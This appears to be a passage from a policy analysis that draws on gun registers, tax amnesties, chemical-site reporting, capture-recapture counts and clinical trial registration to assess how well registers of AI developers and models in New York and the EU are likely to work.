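The first row comes from RNZ's *100,000 guns put on Firearms Registry* (2024), the second from New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) and the third from the Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026). About 65,000 licence holders had yet to register at the end of August. An average of 98 people a day must register to finish by the deadline, and an average of 132 a day have done so since the register opened. New Zealand is therefore ahead of schedule, although the last owners may be the hardest to persuade.

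The 70% is not yet a compliance rate, because most of the remaining owners have presumably done nothing to bring their deadline forward and are still within the law. An owner who bought a gun last year and didn't register it is already breaking the law, but the published totals don't separate such owners from those whose deadline hasn't passed.

The number of guns is also less certain than the number of owners. The police projected in June that the register would hold 1.1 million firearms by mid-2028, or five for each of about 220,000 licence holders. But over the next ten weeks the register gained 15,196 people and only 32,547 guns, or about two per new person. Perhaps active buyers with large collections registered first. If the remaining owners also add two guns each, the final total will be about 846,000. Officials would then struggle to tell whether the missing 250,000 or so guns had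 never existed or owners had failed to declare them. Honest mistakes add to the uncertainty. Bird, the regulator's acting head, has acknowledged errors in manual entries and complaints that the online system is "a bit clunky".

### Why the results differ

The countries and states differed in several ways at once, so these cases can't isolate the effect of any one difference, but one that stands out is whether the government already had a list of licensed owners. New Zealand can write to each of its remaining licence holders by name. New York did not license most rifle owners outside New York City, and its police had no way of knowing which households to ask. A prior list raises the chance of detecting people who don't register, without any search, and provides a more reliable total for calculating the compliance rate.

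Licensing may also help because licence holders have something to lose. A New Zealander who wants to keep hunting needs to stay on good terms with the regulator, whereas a New Yorker could keep an unregistered rifle and never deal with the state police again. Licence holders have also already accepted some official oversight, so part of the success in New Zealand and Brazil may come from who they are rather than from how the register is designed.

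In New Zealand, each purchase brings an owner to the register. New York, however, banned new sales of the weapons it required people to register, so owners who missed the April 2014 deadline had no later purchase of that kind to prompt them to file.

The ban may also have discouraged registration by giving owners reason to suspect that the legislature, having stopped sales, would take existing guns next. Connecticut and California also combined registration with bans. Brazil complicates this explanation, because most people complied even though its decree also suspended new purchases of the more powerful weapons by private owners. New Zealand had banned most semi-automatic weapons in 2019, but its register covers guns that people may still buy and sell.

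Enforcement also differed. New York relied partly on elected sheriffs in counties that opposed the law, while New Zealand used its single national police force and Brazil its federal police. On 23 September 2026, New Zealand moved the register from the police to a separate regulator. In the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026), the responsible minister, Nicole McKee, argued that people "are more likely to comply" when they trust the regulator. This is plausible, but 70% of licence holders had already registered while the police were in charge.

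### Gun owners and AI developers

The American rates, which run from 0.6% to 12.5%, are a bad starting point for predicting how many AI developers will register in New York. They come from hundreds of thousands of private individuals, each of whom could keep a rifle at home with almost no risk that anyone would ask about it. The state's AI law applies to perhaps ten large companies, few enough that an official could write to every likely candidate in an afternoon. Most of them advertise the models that make them subject to the law, and they depend on chip makers, cloud companies and business customers who would notice a legal dispute. In these respects they resemble New Zealand's licence holders more than New York's rifle owners, although no AI developer needs a licence.

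The new register also differs from the gun register in being public. New York's gun owners couldn't see how few of their neighbours had registered until a court case revealed it. The state will publish the names of the AI developers that file, so competitors, journalists and customers can see who is missing. If nearly all of the best-known companies file, that puts pressure on the rest to do the same, but if several refuse, their visible absence may encourage others to refuse too.

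Some of the gun evidence applies to AI developers, including the timing of registrations. GunsAmerica reported that ATF had received about 125,000 applications for braced pistols by the end of April 2023, so roughly half of the total arrived in the final month before the deadline. New York's AI developers have until 1 January to register, so almost all of them could still comply on time even if the list were nearly empty in early December.

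Like gun owners in Brazil and the United States, developers may also hold off registering during a lawsuit, even if they intend to comply. The outcome would then depend on the court. Brazilian owners registered in large numbers after the country's Supreme Court took up the decree, while the American rule on pistol braces was struck down.

As with firearm owners, it will probably be unclear how many AI developers must register, because some companies that have trained a very large model keep their revenue or computing records private. Most estimates of how many of these companies the law covers will come from people who want it to look either useless or indispensable. New York could reduce the dispute by publishing its own estimate of how many developers the law covers, along with its method, before it reports how many have filed.

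New Zealand's experience is most relevant to the European Union, where companies must notify the Commission of each model. The Commission can easily list the large developers, just as New Zealand could list its licence holders. But it relies on developers to report models the public has never seen, much as New Zealand relies on owners to declare every gun they have. The Commission could therefore have a complete list of developers but a much less complete list of models.

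## What tax amnesties bring into the open

Tax offices have long asked people to declare what they have hidden, and economists have used tax records to find out who accepted and what those people did next. A tax amnesty lets anyone report undeclared income or assets for a limited time and pay a lower penalty than usual, often with a promise that they won't be prosecuted. The government also warns that it will punish anyone it catches later more harshly. Many countries also have a permanent version, usually called voluntary disclosure, which collects all the unpaid tax but reduces or drops the fine.

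Some developers will miss the registration deadline, and some models and chips will be older than the law. In both cases the government has to decide, as it would with a tax amnesty, how much to forgive and how long to wait.

### Why an evader would come forward

Suppose someone has hidden income on which the tax would be 100, and would pay 250 in total if caught. With a 10% chance of detection, hiding the income costs 25 on average. An offer to settle for 120 (the tax plus a fine of 20) would cost nearly five times as much, so this person should ignore it. Langenmayr (2015) notes in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* that people who rationally chose to evade will disclose only if they have since learned something new, for example that a former bank employee has sold customer data to the tax office.

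The offer becomes attractive once the chance of detection passes 48%, because 48% of 250 is 120. The government could instead leave the risk unchanged and cut the price below 25, but it would then be forgiving most of the tax itself. Amnesties often combine lower penalties with a higher risk of detection, so a large response doesn't show which of the two changes people responded to.

### Leniency and the risk of detection

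In 2009 the United States offered reduced penalties to people who disclosed hidden foreign accounts, while making those accounts easier to find. The Swiss bank UBS agreed to reveal the identities of 4,450 American customers, and several tax havens signed agreements to share information. Account holders could enter a disclosure programme from March to October. Those who did paid six years of back tax with interest, a penalty of 20% of that tax, and another 20% of the assets' value. In return they avoided prosecution and the normal penalty for willful concealment, which could reach half the account's balance or more for each violation.

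The United States already had something close to a register of foreign accounts, because anyone with more than $10,000 in them must file a yearly report. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2019), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, used these reports to count about 40,000 new disclosers a year from 2005 to 2008 and about 90,000 in 2009. They attribute the extra 50,000 people, whose accounts held about $100 billion, to the crackdown. The financial crisis is an unlikely explanation, because filings by Americans living abroad hardly changed that year.

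Only about 15,000 of the new disclosers had entered the programme. Most of the others began filing without admitting any wrongdoing. The programme's leniency can't explain their decision, since they had turned it down. Most did not correct their earlier reports and so probably paid no back tax, which was a better deal than the programme offered, although they could still face prosecution. Some had paid their taxes all along and had never heard of the form.

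People were willing to pay for the programme's protection mainly where they expected the government to find them. About 45% of participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with less than 10% of those whom the crackdown had prompted to file outside the programme. The pattern was reversed for accounts in the Cayman Islands, which the crackdown had not targeted.

Argentina's amnesties also suggest that a low penalty is not enough to get people to disclose hidden assets. The highest penalty was 8% of the assets disclosed in 2009, and there was none in 2013–15, yet people disclosed assets worth only 0.5% to 1.3% of GDP in these two amnesties. The 2016 amnesty charged up to 15%. *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets* (Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo, 2025) reports that about 255,000 people and companies disclosed assets worth 21% of GDP in that amnesty. By then Argentina had signed agreements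 to exchange tax information with Uruguay, Switzerland and the United States, and reporters had just published the Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies.

The risk of detection was probably the largest influence on disclosure, but it wasn't the only one. The new president, Mauricio Macri, was popular with wealthy Argentines. His government forgave all past tax on the disclosed assets, cut the wealth tax and talked of abolishing it. People also disclosed domestic assets worth more than 3% of GDP, although enforcement inside Argentina had not changed. Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo do not claim to measure each influence separately, but they point out that the main exchanges of information began only in 2018 and that prosecutions remained rare, so people must have responded to what they expected the government to learn.

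The best attempt to isolate the effect of the risk of detection comes from Colombia, where the Panama Papers appeared in the middle of a disclosure programme. From 2015 to 2017, Colombians could declare hidden wealth and pay a penalty instead of past taxes. The penalty was 10% of the wealth's value in the first year, 11.5% in the second and 13% in the third. *Can Wealth Taxation Work in Developing Countries?* (Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, 2019) compared wealthy taxpayers named in the leak with other wealthy taxpayers, before and after it. Being named raised the chance of disclosing by 27 percentage points. Among those not named, the chance had been about 3% before the leak, and the leak did not appear to raise it.

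That is strong evidence that people respond to a threat aimed at them personally, though the leak was only part of the threat. The tax office had also written to those named to ask for documents, and Colombia had announced an information agreement with Panama. But *Wealth Taxation in Developing Countries* (Londoño-Vélez, 2021) reports that only 4% of the programme's 11,927 disclosers were named in the leak. Those who disclosed in 2015 did so before the leak and before Colombia made tax evasion a crime, so leniency probably mattered more to them, though they too may have noticed that Colombia was signing information agreements with other countries.

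### Reporting in later years

In Colombia, people who disclosed wealth under a tax amnesty kept reporting it in later years. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha compared 1,777 people who disclosed in 2015 with 43,181 who never did. The two groups' reported wealth had moved in parallel until then. Afterwards, the disclosers' reported wealth rose 49% relative to the others', and the gap remained in 2017. They also paid 39% more income tax.

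In Argentina, total declared wealth was more than 50% higher five years after the amnesty. In the United States, the capital income that programme participants reported roughly doubled by the year after disclosure. It rose by 63% among new filers outside the programme, but some of them had just opened their first foreign account. After adjusting for these people, Johannesen and colleagues estimate that hidden-account holders outside the programme responded at least as strongly as participants. They also estimate that disclosure brought in an extra $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion in tax a year, but this relies on that first year, so it is weaker evidence of lasting honesty than the Colombian result.

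One reason for the persistence is that wealth carries over from year to year. If a declared account vanishes from the next return, the tax office can ask where it went. A register of developers should work in a similar way, because the office that keeps it will notice if a listed company fails to renew. This is less true of a register of models, because the office can't tell from last year's notification whether a company has since trained another one.

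Argentina is also an example of the later burden that registrants fear. The wealth tax had fallen to 0.25% by 2018, and the government had proposed to abolish it the next year. Instead, the top rate on foreign assets rose to 2.25% in 2019, including on assets that owners had only recently disclosed. The richest Argentines then reported less wealth, and more Argentines declared that they had moved their tax residence to Uruguay.

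### How much stayed hidden

Each study also estimates how much wealth the country's residents held offshore, which allows a rough calculation of the share they disclosed.

| Country | Foreign assets newly disclosed | Estimated offshore wealth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | About $100 billion | About $1,000 billion | 10% |
| Colombia, 2015–17 | 1.4% of GDP | 9% of GDP | 16% |
| Argentina, 2016–17 | About 17% of GDP | 36.5% of GDP | 46% |

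The shares are approximate. The totals include accounts their owners had already declared, which makes the amnesties look less effective than they were. Colombia's total also relies mostly on bank data from 2007, before its wealth tax reached its highest rates. Still, disclosures under one of the largest amnesties on record came to less than half of the estimated total. American evaders had other options, such as moving money to less cooperative havens or hiding it behind anonymous companies.

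### The case against amnesties

Success on Argentina's scale is unusual. *Tax Amnesties*, a review for the International Monetary Fund (Le Borgne and Baer, 2008), concluded that amnesties rarely succeed and that their costs often exceed their benefits. The most successful ones relied on improving the tax office's ability to enforce the law, which suggests that a government with limited money should spend it on enforcement first.

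The revenue can be small. Colombia collected penalties worth 0.21% of GDP over three years. Argentina collected 1.8%, which roughly matched the wealth tax it had lost on the disclosed assets since 2002, so evaders as a group paid about as much wealth tax as honest owners would have, but years late. Erdogdu (2022) calls amnesties fundamentally unfair and expects them to damage compliance in the longer run, especially in countries with weak institutions, but concedes that there is little evidence either way. Argentina tried to limit resentment by exempting taxpayers with a clean record from the wealth tax for three years.

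A more serious objection is that an amnesty gives people a reason to evade in the first place. The person in the earlier example owes 100 and would pay 250 if caught. Suppose there is also a one-in-four chance that a leak raises the risk of detection from 10% to 80%. Without an amnesty, evading costs about 69 on average and saves 31. If the person can wait for the leak and then settle for 120 under an amnesty, the average cost drops to 49 and the saving rises to 51. Someone who would feel too guilty to evade for a saving of 31, but not for 40, will pay honestly without the amnesty and evade with it.

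Langenmayr derives this result formally and then tests it on the American programme of 2009. She compared American deposits in offshore banking centres with a weighted mix of deposits from other countries, chosen to resemble America's before the programme began. American deposits rose relative to the mix, which she interprets as more evasion. The test is limited because banking statistics don't separate declared deposits from undeclared ones, and 2009 was an unusual year for banks. But its result agrees with the theory, and Johannesen and colleagues' results don't contradict it, since a programme can bring out 50,000 old evaders and still encourage some new ones.

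In Langenmayr's model, offering voluntary disclosure still raises revenue after costs if it saves the tax office enough investigative work. Investigating a hidden account is expensive for the office, whereas the owner already has the documents or can get them from the bank. German tax officials confirmed in a survey that these savings matter, and Langenmayr estimates that each disclosure in Germany brought in about €38,000 to €51,000.

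Repeated amnesties make waiting more attractive, particularly if people can predict the next one. *Economic and political determinants of tax amnesties in the U.S. states* (Le Borgne, 2006) found that states were more likely to declare an amnesty when their budgets were under strain, so news of a deficit could help evaders predict one. Argentina held five amnesties between 1983 and 2016, then another in 2024. An Argentine who refused to pay 8% in 2009 could have paid nothing in an amnesty four years later. But anyone who waited until 2016 had to pay up to 15%, and that amnesty succeeded despite the many before it.

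The critics are right when a government has no new way to find evaders and is likely to offer another amnesty. The defenders have a better case when the government offers only one amnesty, just before a permanent improvement in detection. The fine for those who disclose should also rise with the risk of being caught. In the World Economic Forum's *Do tax evaders really blow the whistle on themselves?* (2015), Langenmayr advises governments to consider raising this fine if they expect detection to keep improving.

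The complaint about revenue hardly matters for a register of AI models, because the register's purpose is to collect information. Waiting is a worse problem for a register than for a tax office, which loses fairly little when it receives its money five years late with interest. If an authority learns of a frontier model three years late, the developer may already have retired it.

### Models and chips older than the law

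A law's first registration window differs from an amnesty because nobody has broken the law yet, so the government is only giving developers time to comply. For example, Article 111 of the EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. As worded, this extension covers the duty to notify, which already applies to newer models, as well as the more demanding duties.

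Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is an example. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the EU's threshold. Meta has until August 2027 to bring the model into line with the Act. Its weights are open, so people will still be able to download and run copies long after Meta has moved on to other models.

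A two-year delay is reasonable for duties that require a company to test an old model or reconstruct how it was trained, but it is hard to justify for a notice that the model exists. The delay leaves some models off the EU's list for reasons unrelated to compliance, like New Zealand gun owners whose deadline to register is still in the future. It could also lead to arguments over what counts as an old model if a provider keeps training one and sells it under the same name. However, there is little sign that developers rushed to beat the cut-off. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify for the delay.

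A developer qualifies under New York's law if it has trained a frontier model at any time, so the state needs no separate rule for old models. The portal opened 52 days before the law takes effect. This is a short window, but the statement consists mostly of names, addresses and owners.

Chips are harder, because an owner may have bought them years ago through a reseller and moved them since. A government could exempt existing chips and register only new ones, and the unregistered share of computing power would then shrink as the total grew. If the total doubled every year and nobody retired any chips, those sold before the law would provide half of it after one year and an eighth after three. But AI can change a lot in three years, and the exempt chips would include any smuggled past export controls. Owners of smuggled chips would be the closest equivalent to tax evaders, since registering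 would mean admitting an earlier offence.

### What a first window should contain

Tax evaders, like the owners of braced pistols, tend to file close to the deadline. In Argentina most disclosures came in December 2016, shortly before the top penalty rose from 10% to 15%. In Colombia the penalty rose by only 1.5 points a year and most people waited until the last year, though the new criminal law may also have prompted them. A long registration window for AI models would therefore mostly delay the filings. A sensible rule might give developers 60 days to identify themselves and list their existing models, and a year to submit technical details that take time to assemble.

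The authority should write to every company it thinks the law covers, by name, before the window closes. The Colombian results suggest that this would do more than general publicity. After the deadline, the authority should start receiving new information, ideally from a date that the law announces in advance. This could be reports from cloud companies or chip sellers, similar to the foreign bank data that was about to reach Argentina. A warning without a new source of information would resemble Argentina's two failed amnesties.

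Developers that miss the window need a way to come forward later. New York's fine grows by $1,000 a day, so a developer that realized after two years that it should have registered could owe $730,000 if it came forward then, and more if it waited. A permanent discount for developers that file before the office contacts them would reduce this problem without a second amnesty. Langenmayr's argument implies that the discount should be modest. A late developer should pay at least the assessments it avoided plus an additional charge, because otherwise waiting would be cheaper than filing on time.

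The discount should cover only the failure to register. Extending it to smuggling or harm caused by an unregistered model might bring in a few more owners, but it would weaken the deterrent against those offences for everyone else. With the narrower discount, the register would miss some illegally obtained chips, and investigators would have to find them in other ways.

A government should also be careful about what it promises in return for registration. No legislature can guarantee that its successors won't regulate registered developers more heavily, and Argentina's plans for taxing the wealthy changed quickly. A government can more credibly promise to limit who sees the filings and to penalize officials who leak them.

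## How authorities find the unregistered

To find unregistered developers, an authority needs information from someone other than the developers. Tax offices have the most experience with this problem. They get information from taxpayers (self-reports) and from employers, banks and others who deal with those taxpayers (third-party reports). People are far more honest about their income when a third party reports it too.

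### Income with and without an outside record

The best evidence comes from a Danish experiment reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). It used a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who had filed tax returns. The tax office thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately left the other half alone. Tax offices normally audit returns that look suspicious, so they learn little about everyone else, but a random half of a representative sample can stand for the whole country.

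Danish employers, banks and pension funds report about 95% of personal income directly to the tax office, which fills in those parts of the return. Auditors found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3% of this income, compared with roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayer could report. Overall evasion was only about 2% of income because people could hide so little of it.

The following year, the tax office sent randomly chosen people in both groups a letter warning of a possible audit. The letters led people to declare more of the income they reported themselves but had no noticeable effect on income that others reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

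Reporting by employers helps explain why most people declare most of their income even though audits are rare. A computer compares the employer's figure for a salary with the taxpayer's every year, so the chance of detection depends little on the audit rate. In Becker's terms, the probability of detection, p, is close to one for wages and close to the audit rate for cash earnings.

In the study by Kleven and colleagues, whether a person had income that no one else reported explained far more of the evasion than traits such as age, sex and church membership. Differences in honesty therefore seem unlikely to be the main reason people with self-reported income evaded more, although the study can't rule this out because it assigned audits at random but not types of income.

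The pattern in the United States is similar. In the latest official figures, for the 2022 tax year, misreporting was about 1% for wages and 55% for income with little or no outside reporting (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*).

| Type of income | Share misreported or evaded |
|---|---|
| Denmark, reported by third parties | About 0.3% |
| Denmark, self-reported | Roughly 40% |
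| US, reported by third parties, with tax withheld | 1% |
| US, reported by third parties, no tax withheld | 6% |
| US, little or no third-party reporting | 55% |

The IRS projected the American figures from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, so the underlying data are older than the figures suggest. Its next update, due in autumn 2025, had not appeared by 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026).

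Most of this evidence concerns people who file a return and leave something out. A developer that never registers is more like someone who files no return. Of the $696 billion in tax that Americans failed to pay on time for 2022, the IRS attributes $63 billion to people who didn't file. It receives wage and bank records for many of them, but these records help only if someone acts on them. In September 2026 the agency was planning a further crackdown, after a report found that its earlier efforts had fallen short (Cohn 2026, *IRS plans to take action against nonfilers of tax returns*).

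For AI, the nearest equivalents of employers and banks are chip sellers, cloud companies and power suppliers. If no law requires them to report, a registration office has to use lists that others compiled for other purposes.

### Matching lists of chemical sites

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied on chemical sites to report themselves under a programme that began in 2007. Any site holding one of 322 chemicals above a set quantity had to fill in an online survey, which DHS used to identify likely terrorist targets.

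On 17 April 2013, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertiliser distributor in West, Texas, killing at least 14 people and injuring more than 200. The company had told the state in 2012 that it held 270 tons, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers*, it had not contacted the Department of Homeland Security.

The West plant was missing from the register, but it may not have broken the reporting rule. The reporting threshold for fertiliser was one ton, but it counted only ammonium nitrate in transportable containers, such as bags, and DHS never found out how the plant had stored its supply. According to GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014), DHS did not know for certain whether the plant should have filed.

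After the explosion, GAO compared DHS's list with state records. In Texas, three lists together named 189 sites with ammonium nitrate, and only 52 of them had filed with DHS. The lists had different rules, so some of the other 137 had no duty to file. DHS also compared lists and wrote to 106 Texas sites that might have broken the rule. Many replied that they had no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria.

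The exercise was more productive nationally. *Key GAO Findings and Recommendations (2012-2019)* (Anderson, 2019) reports that by July 2015 DHS had identified about 1,000 more sites that should have filed. Since 36,811 had filed by the start of that year, the compliance rate before the search can't have been much above 97%. It could have been much lower, because matching finds only sites already known to another agency. In June 2018 DHS was still working through 43 lists from 34 state governments.

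Fines played little part. Between fiscal year 2015 and August 2018, DHS issued five penalty orders worth less than $39,000 in total, and only two involved a failure to submit the survey. Most of the sites found through matching presumably complied after receiving only a letter.

Matching companies by name can be difficult. GAO found about 100 importers and exporters of ammonium nitrate that might have had to file and apparently hadn't, but DHS pointed out that a company may use different names and addresses with different agencies. New York's AI office should have less trouble, because its disclosure statement is meant to include every name under which a developer does business.

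A chemical site that files a report can still get the facts wrong. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked sites to calculate how far a toxic cloud from their chemicals could cause serious harm. The Government Accountability Office redid the calculation for a random sample and estimated that about 44% of sites with a toxic release threat had misreported the distance. In 2016 DHS began collecting the underlying data and calculating the distances itself. An AI authority could likewise ask for a model's parameter count, training tokens and chip hours, and calculate the training compute itself.

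Some registers seem to become more complete with age. In 1991, the American toxics inventory was missing about a third of the factories it should have included. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017) found far fewer violations, though it could only find those detectable from the data.

Congress let the chemical register's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023, so CISA, the DHS agency that ran it, can no longer require sites to report. Four months later the agency estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals, and it no longer had an accurate national picture (Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*). The programme was still closed in September 2026, when GAO's *Chemical Security* reported that staff working on the chemical sector had fallen from 214 to 52 in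 a year. At 200 new sites every four months, a list of 40,000 goes out of date slowly, but a list of frontier models would be of little use after a year or two without new filings.

### Estimating how many are missing

Authorities can also use two lists to estimate how many developers are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, tag them and put them back, then return later for a second catch. If 80% of the second catch have tags, the first catch probably contained about 80% of the fish in the lake.

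For a register, the formula is

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ is the number of developers on the register, n₂ is the number on an independent list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the register holds 40 developers that the law covers, an independent list holds 30, and 24 are on both. The total is then about 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, and the compliance rate is 40 / 50, or 80%. The two lists name 46 developers between them, so about four are on neither.

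The estimate is right only if being on one list doesn't make a developer more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, because a famous company is more likely both to register and to be noticed by whoever compiles the outside list. The example below keeps the same totals but divides the developers into two groups.

| Developers | True number | On the register | On the outside list | On both |
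|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 30 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| Obscure | 40 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| All | 70 | 40 | 30 | 24 |

The formula still gives a total of 50 and a compliance rate of 80%, but the true figures are 70 and 57%. The outside list consists mainly of well-known companies, all of which registered, so checking it against the register overstates compliance among everyone else.

Applying the formula to each group separately corrects the error, giving 30 × 22 / 22 = 30 well-known developers and 10 × 8 / 2 = 40 obscure ones. But the second estimate depends on only two companies that appear on both lists. It would have been 80 with one such company and about 27 with three.

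In the Alabama data from GAO's report on ammonium nitrate, DHS listed 71 sites and the state listed 57, with 37 on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 109, which implies that roughly 18 sites were on neither list and that DHS's list covered 65%. This estimate could also be too high, because the two lists had different rules and some sites had to report to only one government, which reduces the overlap. Failed matches also raise the estimate. If five sites appeared under different names on the two lists, the overlap would be 42 and the estimated total would fall to 96.

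New York's register will probably be too small for the method to give a useful percentage. Suppose eight developers register and an outside list names six developers, five of whom are on the register. The estimated compliance rate is 83%, but one more match would make it 100% and one fewer would make it 67%. With a list that short, an official should write to the missing company instead of estimating a rate.

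### Public evidence about large models

Independent lists of AI models already exist. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database with estimates of training compute. By June 2025, the group had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the number must have grown since then.

Epoch's estimates of training compute are best when a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, because Epoch can then use the usual rule of thumb. Otherwise, it may work from the number of chips and the length of the training run, or compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Even the estimates it marks as confident can be wrong by a factor of about three. A model that it puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore have used anything from 0.7 × 10^25, which is under the EU's threshold, to 6 × 10^25, so the estimate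 is enough to justify writing to the developer but not fining it.

Published papers can show that a model is below a registration threshold as well as above it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. An official who used all 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. Mistakes like this would lead authorities to send unnecessary letters, as DHS did to fertiliser dealers in Texas.

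Many leading developers no longer publish the size, hardware or training compute of their models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, omitted all three. Developers are less likely to withhold benchmark results, because they want to advertise them, but these results are a poor guide to training compute. A small model can score well if it is trained on a larger model's answers, and better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given score each year.

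Public leaderboards sometimes reveal a model before its developer announces it. In spring 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o under a code name on a site where users compare anonymous chatbots. People could see that somebody had a strong new model, but they had to guess whose it was.

Epoch's database would make a good second list for capture-recapture, with some precautions. It counts models, so someone would have to group them by company and then check each company's revenue. It is also likely to over-represent the companies most likely to register. Once New York publishes its list, anyone compiling a database can copy names from it, and the two lists will then overlap for reasons unrelated to compliance. The state could avoid that last problem by saving a copy of the outside list before publishing its own.

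### Complaints and whistleblowers

Tips can reveal facts that nobody has published. To find chemical sites that have not submitted their accident plans, the EPA checks other databases and invites information from the public. In a 2024 study of fraud inside organisations, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips had exposed 43% of the cases and about half of those tips came from employees. A developer's failure to register isn't necessarily fraud, but as with fraud, the people most likely to know about it work for the company.

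In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report in any official EU language and stay anonymous even when the office sends them questions. EU law has protected workers from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act only since 2 August 2026. Companies that build products on another company's model also have a right to complain formally to the AI Office, and they have a commercial reason to do so if the supplier doesn't give them the information they need.

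New York has no special channel for reporting a failure to register, but its general labour law protects employees who tell a public body about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. The public list should help them, because they can check whether their employer is on it. An employee in Europe may know that a model took more than 10^25 operations to train but have no way to check whether the legal department has notified the Commission.

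The value of a whistleblower channel depends on how many people know about an unregistered model. If each of them independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87% when 200 people know and 18% when 20 do. The 1% is a guess, and colleagues don't decide independently, since one person's silence makes it easier for others to stay quiet. Still, a large company training a very large model would take a considerable risk by hiding it. A small group with automated help could keep the secret more easily.

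Most tips will be wrong or irrelevant, as many of the Texas letters were. Rivals may also complain to cause trouble. An office can screen tips with little effort if it asks the company a factual question before opening a formal case.

### Models used only inside a company

This public evidence is weakest for a model that a company trains and uses only for its own work. Such a model has no customers and may never appear on a leaderboard or in a paper, which would leave Epoch nothing to record. Employees are the people most likely to reveal it, but they may have signed confidentiality agreements and hold valuable shares in the company.

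Even a model that a company eventually releases can stay out of sight for months beforehand. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI announced it in March 2023. If the EU's two-week deadline had applied then, it would have passed about seven months before outsiders had a model to look up. A harmful accident during internal testing could happen in those months.

Finding the unregistered is a bigger problem for the EU, which requires notice of each model, than for New York, which registers companies. The EU's duties apply to providers that place a model on the European market, so a purely internal model may fall outside the law. In that case, the provider is complying, and the gap is in what the law covers.

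Outside lists are of little help in finding these models, but the Danish experiment suggests another approach. Its auditors checked what people already known to the tax office had left out. Most organisations able to train a very large model in secret are probably companies that have already released one. An authority could therefore ask every known developer each year to list all its training runs above the threshold, including those for unreleased models, and check a few randomly chosen answers against computing records. In Denmark, a letter warning of an audit was enough to make people declare more of the income that nobody else reported.

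## Making registration a condition of doing business

An authority that can't find an unregistered developer can still put pressure on it if the businesses the developer depends on refuse to deal with it. A gatekeeper is a business or institution that turns away unregistered developers. Gatekeepers raise m in the earlier formula, which is what a developer loses by staying silent, apart from any penalty.

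Suppose, as before, that registering costs a developer $2 million a year. If the developer has $500 million in annual sales and keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit, losing 1% of its sales costs it $2 million a year. Gatekeepers that account for slightly more than 1% of its sales would therefore be enough to make it register, even though New York's daily fine alone would not be.

Gatekeepers also choose whether to enforce the requirement, and turning someone away usually loses them business. They will check registration reliably only if they value the register or expect a penalty for ignoring it.

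### Medical journals and unregistered trials

Medical researchers need to publish, which gives journal editors power over them. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider a clinical trial for publication only if researchers had entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and researchers had until 13 September to register older trials. A register lets readers notice when a company runs a trial and never publishes the result.

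*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counted entries in the main American register before and after that deadline. The total rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. The table shows the trials that tested a treatment, which made up most of the total.

| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
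| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

American law already required companies to register some drug trials, so the increase might have come from companies complying late with that law. The best evidence against this is that registrations of company trials outside the drug-approval process, which the law did not cover, rose from 77 to 1,348 in under five months.

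Part of the increase was a backlog of trials already running, which researchers had to register by the deadline. Registrations in one Japanese register also peaked around September 2005, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, and then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. Japan's health ministry made registration a condition of its research grants in April 2007, but monthly registrations didn't begin to rise until June 2008.

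The editors called the response "overwhelming" in *Clinical trial registration*, their own review two years later. The rule bound only 12 journals, though many others copied it. But a count of registrations doesn't give a compliance rate. Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois (2018), in *Registration of published randomized trials*, combined 40 studies covering 8,773 published trials and estimated that researchers had registered 53% of them, and only 20% in advance. The share registered rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015, so the 2005 jump in registrations was the start of a slow improvement. These figures leave out trials that nobody submitted to a journal, which editors have no power over.

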